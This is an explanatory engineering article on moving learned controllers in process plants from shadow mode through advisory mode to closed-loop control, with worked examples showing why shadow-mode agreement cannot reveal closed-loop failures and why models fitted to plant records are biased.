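# Staged rollout of learned controllers in process plants, from shadow mode to closed-loop control

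## How a process plant is controlled and how authority is handed over in stages

Process plants, such as oil refineries, chemical works, paper mills and power stations, make their products by moving, heating, mixing and reacting material, usually around the clock. A single chemical plant may have thousands of measurements and control loops (Skogestad, 2017, *Economic Plantwide Control*). Operators and automatic controllers adjust valves, pumps and heaters to keep temperatures, pressures and purities where they should be. In most plants, the automatic controllers follow rules that an engineer chose and can read.

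The developers of a learned controller instead fit its rule to data or train it in a simulation, often as a neural network, and nobody can point to a line of code that explains a given move. Companies usually introduce such a controller in stages. They first run it beside the incumbent control (whatever ran the process before) without showing operators its output, then let it advise the operators, then let it act within narrow limits, and widen the limits if the results remain good. The controller's authority grows from stage to stage. This authority covers which variables it may change, how far, how fast and without whose consent.

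### Feedback

Adjusting the temperature of a shower involves feedback, because each turn of the tap changes the temperature, and the person uses the new temperature to decide how to turn the tap next. Suppose the water is cold and she turns up the hot tap. For a few seconds nothing happens, because the pipe is still full of cold water, so she turns the tap further. Then the water becomes far too hot, and she turns the tap back too far.

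A bather who waits for each turn of the shower tap to take effect settles on a comfortable temperature and can hold it even when someone runs a tap elsewhere in the house. If she is too impatient, the water swings between scalding and freezing for as long as she stands there. Each turn is reasonable given the temperature at that moment, so checking the turns one at a time would not reveal the fault, which is in their sequence. Much of the difficulty in testing a learned controller arises because its faults can also lie in a sequence of individually reasonable actions.

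Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, defines control as actively using a process's inputs to counteract disturbances, so that its outputs stay close to their setpoints (target values). Engineers call the inputs manipulated variables and the outputs controlled variables. Skogestad adds that only feedback can change the dynamics of a process, for example by stabilising an unstable one. A poorly designed feedback controller can also make a stable process oscillate.

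### The layers of control

The lowest layer consists of field devices, which are the sensors that measure the process and the valves, pumps and heaters that act on it. The regulatory or base layer, directly above them, consists mostly of PID loops. A PID controller compares one measurement with its setpoint and moves one valve in response to the present error (proportional), the accumulated past error (integral) and the error's rate of change (derivative). These loops run in the plant's distributed control system, or DCS, and stop the process from drifting over seconds. The industry had begun with one operator for each valve, and the first general-purpose PID controller came on the market in 1939.

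The supervisory layer works over minutes and coordinates many loops. It follows targets set by the layer above, switches between constraints as conditions change, and keeps the valves below it from staying fully open or shut. Some plants build this layer from PID controllers and simple logic. Others use model predictive control (MPC), which the textbook chapter *Model Predictive Control* (Seborg et al., 2011) describes as a repeating calculation. The program uses a model of the process to predict the controlled variables some way ahead, calculates a series of moves that would bring them to target within limits, applies only the first move, then measures and calculates again. MPC is prominent in research, but *PID is the future of Advanced Control* (Skogestad, 2026) reports that after fifty years the process industry still uses it mostly in large refineries and petrochemical plants.

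Real-time optimisation, which works over an hour or so, decides where the plant should run to make the most money. It typically minimises a cost of the form

$$J = p_F F - p_P P + p_Q Q$$

where $F$, $P$ and $Q$ are the flows of feed, product and energy and each $p$ is a price. Most plants have no such layer. People do the optimising by hand, or engineers build a rough version of it into the supervisory controls. Higher still come site-wide optimisation, over a day, and scheduling, over weeks.

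Operators work at several layers. They still make many of the decisions above the PID loops, and even where MPC runs, they usually pass the planning department's targets to it (Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou, *MPC*). They also take over when automation fails, so they need to know what it was doing.

The layers stay out of each other's way because they differ in speed. Suppose a lower loop responds to a new setpoint $y_s$ as a simple first-order system:

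$$y(t) = (1 - e^{-t/\tau})\, y_s$$

After one time constant $\tau$, the lower loop has covered 63% of the distance to its new setpoint, and after four it has covered 98%. An upper layer that waits at least four time constants can treat the lower loop as having reached its setpoint. If it acts sooner, the two start reacting to each other's unfinished corrections. Skogestad's rule of thumb is that each layer should be four to ten times slower than the one beneath. The 2026 talk gives the example of a distillation column (a tower that separates liquids by boiling point) with a flow loop at 15 seconds, a temperature loop at 150 seconds and a composition loop at 25 minutes. The rule also applies to a learned controller, which can upset the plant if it changes setpoints faster than the loops below can follow, even when each setpoint is a good one.

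Alarms and safety interlocks are separate from all this. ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems* describes a sequence in which an alarm first alerts the operator that a temperature or pressure is rising. If the operator cannot bring it back down, a safety instrumented system automatically shuts the equipment down. Relief valves and containment dikes back up that system. The British regulator HSE lists 62682 as the standard for alarm management and 61511 as the standard for safety instrumented systems. Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* explains that, under 61511, engineers spread the required risk reduction over several independent layers.

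An independent interlock trips at its set pressure whatever caused the pressure, so a faulty learned controller should not be able to disable it. But a trip can stop production for days, and a controller whose benefit comes from running closer to the limits may trip the interlock more often than the safety engineers assumed when they designed it.

### Two places for a learned controller

A learned controller can write setpoints to the PID loops, or it can open those loops and move the valves itself. The first is like setting the dial on a thermostatic shower mixer, which makes quick corrections on its own, and the second is like adjusting the hot and cold taps by hand.

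MPC engineers have faced this choice for decades. Darby and colleagues recount that early MPC projects often broke an existing temperature loop so that MPC could command the underlying flows directly, because the resulting models looked simpler. The DCS runs its loops every second or few seconds, while MPC typically runs every 30 seconds to 2 minutes, so a disturbance that the PID loop would have absorbed went uncorrected until the next MPC calculation. Engineers now usually keep a loop that works well. Darby and colleagues see a case for direct valve control by MPC where a valve spends more than about a quarter of its time fully open or shut, since a PID loop has no control while the valve is at either limit.

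Setpoint control is also easier to undo than direct valve control. If a supervisory controller crashes or an operator switches it off, the PID loops keep holding the last setpoints they received, and the operator can type in the old ones. If a controller that moves valves directly stops, the valve stays where it was and nothing responds to the next disturbance until another controller takes over from the right starting position. Modern control systems can hold a separate fallback scheme ready, but someone has to design and test it beforehand. In both cases, only the signal can be undone. A PID loop will follow a bad setpoint, and restoring the old one does not remove heat that has already gone into a reactor or fix product that has already gone off specification.

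Most research on learned control keeps the base layer in place. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) describes tuning PID loops as a promising use of learning methods, partly because the loop itself stays standard. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes one design that builds the PID structure into the neural network, and another in which a learned controller sets economic schedules for an MPC system that enforces the constraints. Outside the laboratory, some learned policies do control valves directly, as at a distillation column run by the Japanese company ENEOS Materials.

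### How the controller learned its rule

Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts its decision rule (its policy) to collect more reward over time. The heavy computation happens before deployment, so at each step a trained policy only has to evaluate a function, whereas MPC has to solve an optimisation problem. However, MPC's optimisation problem includes the limits it must respect, while a policy has no such limits built in. Lawrence and colleagues rate constraint handling as straightforward for optimisation-based control and immature for reinforcement learning, which is one reason engineers place fixed external limits on learned controllers.

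Where a controller learns by trial and error affects what the later stages must check. In a simulator, the algorithm can make millions of mistakes without harming the plant. Lademann and colleagues trained a controller for an industrial energy system in a physical model that included the system's own control logic, then ran it on the real installation. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) reports stable operation in both settings. The developers had simplified the task by taking the available actions from the existing rule-based strategy and having the controller act only every 180 seconds. A policy trained in simulation is only as good as the match between simulator and plant, which can worsen as pipes foul and catalysts age.

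Training from plant records avoids the need for a hand-built simulator, but the records cover only what operators did. An algorithm can easily overestimate an untried combination of valve positions, because nothing in the data contradicts the estimate. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepThermal*, worked on this problem for coal-fired power units with 70 to 100 major control variables. They first fitted a neural-network simulator to the operating history. During training they discarded simulated steps where a little input noise changed the prediction sharply, and penalised steps in conditions where the history had little data. The system was running at four plants by then, and they report better combustion efficiency at plants where they deployed it.

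Skogestad is unconvinced by machine learning in process control generally, arguing in the 2026 talk that plants rarely produce data with enough variation in the inputs to learn from, and that a method which needs operating data cannot help a plant that has not yet started up. The point about variation is strong, because a well-run plant's records show mostly small moves around the same few conditions. It does not rule the approach out, as DeepThermal shows. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) also cites energy savings of 14–21% from a controller that learned from records and ran in a working data centre. But the objection gives engineers reason to be suspicious wherever the controller proposes something the operators never tried.

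In online learning, the controller keeps learning while it runs on the plant. Few developers start this way, because a working plant cannot tolerate much experimentation. Bloor and colleagues describe a two-step method for biological batch processes that trains extensively on an approximate model and then adapts the policy on the true process. Adaptation on the plant complicates a staged rollout, because the running controller differs slightly from the one that passed earlier tests.

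Lawrence and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024 and found few physical trials of any kind. Most involved PID tuning or problems with few variables, and the most common test rig was a set of connected water tanks.

### The stages

The table gives the full sequence. "Incumbent" means the incumbent control, operators included.

| Stage | Who acts on the plant | What can go wrong physically | New evidence |
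|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Incumbent; the learned controller has no connection to the plant | Nothing | Behaviour in simulation and on old records, including upsets too dangerous to stage |
| Shadow mode | Incumbent; engineers log the learned controller's actions and nobody uses them | Nothing, if the data link cannot write to the plant | Whether the controller copes with live data, with its gaps and faulty sensors; where it departs from the incumbent |
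| Advisory mode | Operators, by hand, when they agree | An operator follows bad advice, or studies the advice while something else goes wrong | Operators' reasons for refusing; the plant's response to the advice they take |
| Operator-approved setpoints | The system writes a change after an operator accepts it | A bad setpoint passes on a habitual click; a software fault sends the wrong value | Whether the path to the plant works; response to the exact moves computed, but only the accepted ones |
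| Closed loop, tight limits | Learned controller, within narrow bounds | Oscillation, valve wear, slow drift to the edge of the bounds, some off-specification product | How the controller handles the consequences of its own unbroken run of moves |
| Closed loop, wider limits | Learned controller, over more variables or a larger range | Larger upsets that may outrun the operators and reach alarms or trips | Performance across seasons, feedstocks and rare conditions; whether the gains last |

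The early stages are safe because the controller's actions do not reach the plant, but for the same reason they provide little evidence about how it behaves under feedback. Only in closed loop does the controller act on the plant for long enough to show whether it causes oscillations. The tight limits are meant to keep any harm small while engineers find out.

Offline testing can be more formal than a few simulator runs. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) proposes a statistical gate that approves a trained controller, rejects it or abstains, with PID or MPC running the process whenever the gate abstains. On papermaking and a standard chemical-plant benchmark, the gate held wrong approvals to 4.4% with 88.6% coverage, so it seldom abstained. These figures apply only to a stated set of operating requirements and depend on a validated simulator, so the gate complements the later stages but cannot replace them.

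Shadow mode removes the risk from control actions, but the installation is also free of risk only if the new connection runs one way. *LC-Opt* (2025), which plans a rollout for data-centre cooling, is therefore too broad when it describes shadow mode as letting operators check performance without any risk. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, recommends designs in which the plant network pushes data out and the AI system has no standing access back in.

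Few rollouts follow the table row by row. The plan in LC-Opt goes from simulator to physical test rig, then to shadow mode, then to phased production, with no advisory stage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text, also goes straight from shadow mode to what software engineers call a canary, a deployment that exposes only a small share of cases to the new system. A plant with one distillation column cannot expose only a small share of its columns, so the nearest equivalent is a narrow range or a short trial.

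Skipping the operator stages can be sensible for a controller that acts often. One that acts every 180 seconds would need 20 approvals an hour, or 160 in an eight-hour shift, and operators would pay less attention to each request as the shift went on. A slow optimiser that proposes two changes a day can stay in advisory mode permanently. CISA, however, advises operators of critical infrastructure to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warns that when AI acts directly on control, problems can escalate before anyone notices.

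Vendors and researchers also use the names loosely. "Open loop" may mean shadow mode, where nobody acts on the output, or advisory mode, where an operator might. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) uses "advisor mode" to mean replaying historical data and comparing the controller's proposals with what the plant did at the time. No operator receives advice, so this would count as an offline test in the table above. A buyer told that a controller has "run in advisory mode for six months" should ask who saw the advice and how often they followed it.

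## Shadow mode: what is compared and which faults it finds

In shadow mode, a learned controller's actions are logged but not applied, while the existing controller or operator continues to run the plant. Engineers may find from the log that the learned controller misread a sensor, but they can't tell whether it would have kept the process steady, because the process never responded to its actions.

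### A shadow run, step by step

Suppose engineers want a learned controller to set the steam flow to a distillation column every three minutes, which an operator now does by hand. The controller first needs live measurements from the same sensors and network it would use in service. It then computes a steam flow every three minutes on the computer that would run it later. Running it overnight on the day's data would be easier, but would not show whether it can compute each steam flow in time.

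Next, the setup must stop the proposal from reaching the column, which a one-way connection does. Some commercial software has this built in. For example, Yokogawa's *Platform for Advanced Control and Estimation* can run a "Staged" version of a controller, which only reads from the plant, in parallel with a "Live" version that also writes to it.

Because its output is blocked, a controller that normally uses its own last action as an input must use the operator's instead. If the controller proposed 14 tonnes of steam an hour and the operator stayed at 15, the next calculation must start from 15, because the move to 14 never happened. A controller that accumulates past error, as the integral part of a PID loop does, keeps adding up an error it cannot correct, so its proposals can drift to one end of the range even if its rule is sound.

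Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a logging procedure for communication networks that would also suit a plant. For each decision, the program records the time, the action taken, the action proposed, whether the proposal passed a safety check and why, and how the network performed afterwards. CISA also advises logging the inputs and giving the AI system its own identity in the logs, distinct from that of any person or ordinary machine. The performance figures always follow the incumbent controller's action, so the log does not show how the plant would have behaved under the proposed one.

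Engineers then sort the differences by operating condition, because an overall average can hide a large difference in one condition. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023) applied learned predictions to a working drinking-water plant, which alternates between producing water and backwashing its filters. Even the range of valid sensor readings changes with the mode. At such a plant, a controller that differs from the operators by 5% on average might differ by 1% during production and 40% during backwashing.

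Finally, the engineers review the larger differences with the operators, waiting until after the shift so that the operators do not take the proposals as advice. An operator may know that the steam was high because a heat exchanger was leaking, which no sensor measured. The review also helps identify early the proposals that operators will not tolerate later. In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at the chemical company Dow, says that operators who see something they cannot explain have to turn it off, because their job is to keep the plant safe and running.

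CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, followed much of this sequence for a ventilation system. The new controller used MPC rather than a learned rule, but the testing problem was the same. *Virtual Commissioning for Advanced Control* (Schofield, 2023) describes how engineers first ran the controller against a simulation, then added the industrial computers that run the control loops. Next, they connected it to live production data without letting it send commands. In the last test, they fed live data to the simulation and let the controller act on the simulated building. This goes further than a shadow run because the simulated building responds to the controller's commands. In September 2023, they put the controller in charge of one of two air-handling units less than two hours after starting work on site. The quick changeover suggests that the earlier tests had removed most of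 the connection faults, though any that remained would do relatively little harm in a ventilation system.

### The usual measures

Action disagreement is the average gap between the learned controller's proposal $a_t^{L}$ and the incumbent's action $a_t^{I}$, as a share of the allowed range:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{|a_t^{L}-a_t^{I}|}{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}$$

If the steam flow may range from 10 to 20 tonnes an hour, and the controller proposes 14.2 while the operator holds 15, the disagreement at that step is 0.8 tonnes an hour, or 8% of the allowed range.

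The share of proposals outside limits is the fraction in which the controller proposes a value beyond the fixed bounds or too large a step. Engineers should count these before any safety filter trims them, since a filter can hide a bad controller's violations. They should measure the step from the flow actually in force, not from the controller's previous proposal.

For controllers that include a model of the process, engineers can check its short-range predictions:

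$$e_{t+k} = y_{t+k} - \hat{y}_{t+k\mid t}$$

Here $y_{t+k}$ is the measurement $k$ steps later and $\hat{y}_{t+k\mid t}$ is the model's forecast of it at time $t$. The forecast has to assume the incumbent's action, because the plant responded to that action. Many learned policies output an action but no forecast, so engineers have to run a separate model beside them.

*BALLAST* (2026) uses prediction error to decide when a system can leave shadow mode. The system protects industrial plants from attackers by repeatedly changing how the controls are configured. At a new site, it would first spend 14 days making no changes while its simulation learned how the plant behaves. It could leave shadow mode only after the prediction error had stayed below 0.1 for seven consecutive days. This is a sensible test of the simulation, but it does not test the changes the system would later make.

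The last common measure is the share of missed deadlines, the cycles in which the proposal arrives too late to use or not at all. Average computing time is a poor substitute, because a controller that normally takes two seconds but stalls for five minutes once a shift has a good average and would still leave the column without a new setpoint during the stall.

### Faults that a shadow run can find

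| Fault | How it appears in the log |
|---|---|
| Wrong tag (the name of a signal in the control system) or wrong unit | Implausible proposals from the first hour, or a constant offset. A pressure in psi where the training data used bar is about 14.5 times too large. |
| Stale or missing data | One reading repeats exactly while neighbouring sensors move; proposals freeze, then jump when the data return |
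| Latency | Late proposals, often in clusters when the network or computer is busy |
| Forbidden proposals | Values beyond the bounds, or steps that are too large |
| Erratic output | Proposals that swing from cycle to cycle while the plant is steady |
| Conditions absent from training | Inputs outside the range of the training data; large disagreement in one season, product grade or start-up |

Offline tests often miss faults in data and timing because they use cleaned records. In the tobacco study discussed below, the researchers discarded incomplete batches, aligned the timestamps and filled short gaps by interpolation. A controller on live data has to handle the data as it arrives. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) found a similar difference in tests of software upgrades for robots. Isolated tests missed every case of unstable retrying, while shadow runs with live timing caught about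 eight per experiment.

A shadow run can reveal only the faults that appear under the conditions during that run. For example, a two-week run in July will not show how the controller responds to frozen instrument lines, and a month on one feedstock provides little evidence about how it will perform on the next.

### What disagreement and agreement mean

When the controller proposes 14.2 tonnes of steam and the operator holds 15, the column may need less steam than the operators think, or the controller may lack information about a wetter feed that is on its way. The gap is 0.8 tonnes in both cases, so its size does not show which flow is right. Engineers can ask the operator, or look for past occasions when someone ran the column at the lower flow in similar conditions. If nobody ever did, they cannot determine from the shadow run which flow was right.

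Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. On a steady column, a controller that always proposed the present steam flow would agree with the operator almost all the time, but it would do nothing when a disturbance arrived. A controller that learned from the operators' records may also agree with them simply because it copied them. Agreement during upsets is stronger evidence, which is another reason to sort the log by condition. Even then, it shows only that the controller would have made the same choice as the incumbent, not that it would deliver the better performance that usually justifies the project.

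### The shadow-risk score

Bista proposes to judge disagreements with a cost predictor $\hat{C}$, which estimates the cost of taking an action in the current state $s_t$. The shadow-risk score is the predicted cost of the learned action minus the predicted cost of the action taken:

$$\Delta_t = \hat{C}(s_t, a_t^{L}) - \hat{C}(s_t, a_t^{I})$$

A positive score means the predictor rates the learned action as riskier. Bista recommends continuing the shadow run until the score is stable across traffic patterns and link failures. In a plant, the equivalents would be feedstocks, product grades and equipment faults.

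The score depends on the predictor's accuracy. Suppose the predictor estimates that the column costs €500 an hour to run with the operator's steam flow and €480 with the controller's, for a score of −20. If its estimates are typically wrong by €50, the score means very little. Engineers can measure that error by comparing predicted with actual costs, but only for the flows that operators chose. They can't check the estimates for new flows that the controller proposes, which are the ones they need the score to judge.

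The problem is worse if the controller was trained in the same simulation that now predicts the costs. The controller may have learned to exploit a flaw in the simulation, and that flaw will then make the predicted costs of its actions too low. A predictor built from other data is more reliable, though it may still be wrong about flows at which the plant has never run.

Averaging the score can also hide the cases that matter most. Bista gives an invented example of two ways to route network traffic. The first looks better on average because it carries 115 megabits per second, compared with 98 for the second. But its 95th-percentile delay for urgent traffic is 9.8 milliseconds, which breaks the limit of 6, while the second's is 5.4. A plant's mean score over a month could likewise look good despite a few hours of severe predicted losses, so engineers should examine the worst hours separately.

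### The "advisor mode" study

*Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* tested a controller for loosening and conditioning, a step in cigarette making. Tobacco tumbles through a rotating drum for five to eight minutes while nozzles add steam and water. The controller, a form of MPC that keeps updating its process model, is designed to hold the hot-air temperature and the moisture and temperature of the tobacco leaving the drum. The test was an offline replay, but it compared actions much as a shadow run would.

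At each step of the replay, the program reads the recorded state of the drum, the controller computes the action it would take, and the controller's model predicts the next state under that action. The program then discards the prediction and reads the next recorded state, which resulted from the historical action. A mistake by the controller therefore never affects the next state it receives.

The researchers fitted the initial model to 32 batches and tested the controller on 16 others. They scored the results with the process capability index:

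$$C_{pk} = \min\left(\frac{USL-\mu}{3\sigma},\ \frac{\mu-LSL}{3\sigma}\right)$$

$USL$ and $LSL$ are the upper and lower quality limits, $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The index is high when the product stays well inside its limits, and engineers usually want more than 1.33. The median index for outlet moisture was well below 1 under the historical control. The controller's predicted results were better for all three variables.

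This is weak evidence of improvement, because it compares measurements from a drum with predictions from the controller's own model. The measurements contain random noise that the predictions leave out, so the predictions have a smaller $\sigma$ and a higher index even if the controller proposes exactly what the operators did. A fairer comparison would also run the model on the historical actions and compare the two sets of predictions.

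The timing is another reason for doubt. The factory recorded data every second. If each step of the replay also covers one second, a new water flow could hardly have changed the moisture of the tobacco leaving the drum at the next step, because most of that tobacco received its water minutes earlier. The optimiser's settings cover seven inputs, two of which are measured disturbances (the moisture of the incoming tobacco and the total water already added). If the optimiser could vary those two, part of the predicted gain came from changes that no controller can make.

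The study gives some evidence that the controller responds in the right direction. For example, it proposed more water when the moisture fell below target. The researchers generally confined each proposal to within 10% of the historical action, so the controller's closeness to past practice doesn't count in its favor.

Restarting from recorded states does less harm when the aim is to set a single number. *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies* (2026) calculated a scaling factor for a robot arm's movements from recorded demonstrations, then recalculated it from data collected while the robot's policy ran. The second value was within 0.05 of the first.

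### Training in shadow mode

*Stepping Out of the Shadows* (Gassert and Althoff, 2024) uses "shadow mode" for a way of training a reinforcement-learning agent on a real system. At every step, an existing controller and the agent each propose an action, and a switching rule sends one of the two actions to the system. This is not shadow mode in the usual sense, because the agent sometimes acts. The method is meant to avoid giving an untrained agent full control of expensive equipment when no good simulation exists.

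One version of the switching rule compares Q-values, which estimate the total future reward after taking an action in a given state:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_t^{L} & \text{if } Q(s_t,a_t^{L}) > Q(s_t,a_t^{I}) \\ a_t^{I} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the other version, the agent outputs an extra number between 0 and 1 and takes control when it exceeds a threshold.

Gassert and Althoff tested both on a simple simulated task in which a point has to reach a goal in a square that usually contains an obstacle. The existing controller heads straight for the goal and gets stuck if the obstacle is in the way. An agent trained alone, rewarded only for reaching the goal, learned nothing useful. With the existing controller's help, the agent learned to take over mainly behind the obstacle. The combination did better than the existing controller alone, although that controller still supplied more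 than 90% of the actions.

The version with the extra number needed more than a reward at the goal. With that reward alone, the agent left everything to the existing controller. It improved when the researchers also rewarded progress towards the goal, or penalised the agent for deviating from the existing controller's action.

A learned controller may well be most useful in the few situations that the incumbent handles badly, and this method looks for those situations automatically. But mistakes in the test do almost no harm, since a point that would hit the obstacle stays where it is. Like the shadow-risk score, the Q-value rule uses an estimate to compare two actions, but its estimate determines which action reaches the equipment. Gassert and Althoff report that the agent acted more often early in training under this rule, because the Q-values start out random. In a chemical plant, an agent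 that had learned almost nothing would be moving real valves, so it would need strict external limits from the first step.

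## Why shadow mode cannot show closed-loop behaviour

In shadow mode, the incumbent control produces every state that the learned controller receives. If the learned controller proposes too little steam for a distillation column, the incumbent control still keeps the column warm, and the proposal does not affect the next temperature reading. In closed loop, the column would cool, and the controller's next action would depend on that lower temperature. A shadow run therefore cannot test how the controller responds to the results of its own actions.

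### A worked example

Take a tank with liquid flowing in and out. At each step, the level $L$ changes by the inflow $q$ minus the outflow $u$:

$$L_{t+1} = L_t + q_t - u_t$$

The incumbent controller sets the outflow to 0.2 times the level. With an inflow of 1, the level holds at 5, because the outflow is then also 1. The learned controller repeats the last outflow. A network trained to copy the operators of a steady plant could learn a rule close to this one.

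Now the inflow rises to 1.5 and stays there.

| Step | Level under incumbent | Incumbent's outflow | Learned controller's proposal in shadow mode | Disagreement | Level if the learned controller acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 5.50 | 1.100 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 5.90 | 1.180 | 1.100 | 0.080 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 6.22 | 1.244 | 1.180 | 0.064 | 6.5 |
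| 5 | 6.68 | 1.336 | 1.295 | 0.041 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 7.23 | 1.446 | 1.433 | 0.013 | 10.0 |

The disagreement never exceeds 0.1, and it fades as the incumbent brings the level to rest at 7.5. In closed loop, the learned controller leaves the outflow at 1, so the level rises by 0.5 at every step. It reaches 10 after ten steps and keeps rising until the tank overflows.

Over the whole shadow run, the disagreements add up to 0.5, the extra outflow the tank needs. The incumbent adds this outflow in small steps, and after each step the learned controller receives the corrected outflow as its new "last outflow". In closed loop, the incumbent is not there to make even the first increase. Feeding the controller its own last proposal during the shadow run would expose the fault here, but would also make many sound controllers drift.

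A good controller can also do badly in shadow mode. Suppose another learned controller, built to keep the level near 5, sets the outflow to $L - 4$. In closed loop, the level rises to 5.5 and stays there. In shadow mode, the incumbent lets the level climb towards 7.5, where this controller proposes an outflow of 3.5 against the incumbent's 1.5. The disagreement grows to 2 and stays there, but the controller would never set an outflow of 3.5 in closed loop because the level would never get that high. If an engineer ranked the two learned controllers by disagreement, the one that floods the tank would rank above this one.

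### How small errors compound

Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a program to copy an expert's actions, have worked out how bad this problem can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose the learner picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps, the learner's total cost $J$ then satisfies

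$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the learner's $T$ chances to make its first mistake. The other arises because that mistake may lead to states absent from its training data, where it may incur the maximum loss at every remaining step. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the squared term to the learner's inability to recover from a mistake.

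If errors have no lasting effect, a controller that errs 1% of the time makes 1.6 mistakes on average over a shift of 160 actions. But the bound allows an extra cost of 256, which is more than the maximum possible cost of the whole shift. So a 1% error rate in shadow mode doesn't rule out a controller that fails for nearly the whole shift. The error rate would have to be 1 in 16,000 for the bound to fall to 1.6.

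This is a worst case. Some tasks do reach it, but many plants are more forgiving, and Ross and colleagues have a second bound for them:

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uT\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small for a room that gets a degree too warm, and large for a reactor in which heat speeds up the reaction that releases the heat. But a shadow run cannot measure $\epsilon$, which in this bound is the error rate in the states that the learner itself visits.

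Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), lets the learner act and records the states it reaches. An expert then labels each state with the action they would have taken, and the learner trains on the old and new data together. After several rounds, the training data cover the learner's own mistakes. The researchers tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where a crash does no damage. A chemical plant could not use DAgger in shadow mode, because the learner has to act. DAgger also needs an expert who can recover from the learner's mistakes. Its advantage over plain copying depends on this condition, according to *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* reports no advantage in the worst case.

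All these bounds compare a learner with the expert it copies. A learned controller is usually meant to outperform the plant's operators, so it must act differently from them. Its "error rate" in shadow mode is then high by design, and the bounds do not guarantee that it will perform well in closed loop.

### Models fitted to the incumbent's data

An engineer might try to get round the problem by fitting a model of the plant to the log and running the learned controller on the model. Unfortunately, the incumbent's feedback also affects what the model can learn. Suppose the engineer fits the tank's log with

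$$L_{t+1} = a L_t + b u_t + q_t$$

The true values are $a = 1$ and $b = -1$. But the incumbent always sets $u = 0.2L$, so every pair with $a + 0.2b = 0.8$ fits the log perfectly. One such pair is $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0$, which would mean the outflow has no effect and the tank settles by itself. Another is $a = 0.6$ and $b = 1$, which would mean draining the tank raises its level. If the fitting program returns $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0$, the simulated level settles at 7.5 whatever the learned controller does, so the controller that floods the real tank passes the test.

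Real logs also contain unmeasured disturbances. When one raises the level, the incumbent controller opens the outlet, so the valve position is correlated with the disturbance. In *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues (2026) call this correlation the central difficulty of learning a model from closed-loop data, and it biases the standard methods.

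Goodwin, Agüero and colleagues (2008), in *Robust Identification of Process Models from Plant Data*, explain which way the bias goes. Let $G$ be the plant, $C$ the incumbent controller, $r$ the setpoint and $v$ the disturbance. The measurement $y$ and the input $u$ then obey two equations at once:

$$y = Gu + v \qquad\text{and}\qquad y = -\frac{1}{C}u + r$$

The left-hand equation describes the plant, and the right-hand one is the controller's rule, rearranged. If the setpoint moves a lot and disturbances are small, the fitted model is close to $G$. If the setpoint hardly moves, as in normal production, the fitted model is close to $-1/C$, the negative inverse of the existing controller, and the engineer may mistake it for a model of the plant.

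Goodwin and colleagues saw this happen at a continuous metal caster, where a gate valve controls the height of molten metal in a mould. The company had fitted models to data from normal operation and used them to design a new controller, which controlled the level very poorly. The models resembled the negative inverse of the old controller. The engineers then added a test signal to the controller's output and fitted a model using only the frequencies in that signal. This meant discarding most of their data, but the resulting model was close to the theoretical one.

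Good control makes the problem worse. Abdalmoaty and Smith (2024), in *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*, derive the variance of the estimated plant response at each frequency, for a linear plant with little noise:

$$\text{variance} \approx \frac{|H|^2}{|S|^2|R|^2}$$

$H$ describes the disturbances, $R$ is the strength of the test signal and $S$ is the share of a disturbance that remains after feedback. If better tuning reduces $S$ from a fifth to a tenth, the variance quadruples. The plants with the best existing control therefore have some of the least informative records.

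Statistical corrections need information that a plant may not have. Meroi and colleagues divide the main ones into direct methods, which require an accurate model of the disturbances, and indirect methods, which require knowledge of the incumbent controller. Goodwin and colleagues warn that indirect methods go wrong if the real controller departs from its formula, for instance when a valve reaches its limit. If an operator adjusts the steam by hand, there is no formula to use. Meroi and colleagues' own method considers only models that the incumbent would keep stable. This restriction is sensible because the incumbent does keep the real plant stable, but the resulting guarantee doesn't extend to the learned controller.

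### Lippi's three errors

Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, analyses these problems together in neural networks in control loops. Lippi calls the bias just described "closed-loop identification error". The "action error" is the performance lost when a frozen network's own actions move the system away from the states in its training data. If the network keeps learning in order to correct this, the best parameters keep changing as the system moves, and the network's lag behind them is the "tracking error".

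The main theorem estimates how far a frozen network shifts the system:

$$\Delta x \approx (I - \Phi)^{-1}\Lambda\tilde{\theta}$$

Here $\tilde{\theta}$ is the gap between the network's parameters and the best ones, and $\Lambda\tilde{\theta}$ is the resulting push on the system at each step. $\Phi$ describes how much of a deviation remains at the next step. With a single variable, if 80% of a deviation remains after each step, a constant push builds up to a deviation five times its size, and if 98% remains, fifty times. So in a process that recovers slowly, an error that looks negligible in a shadow log can cause a large and lasting shift.

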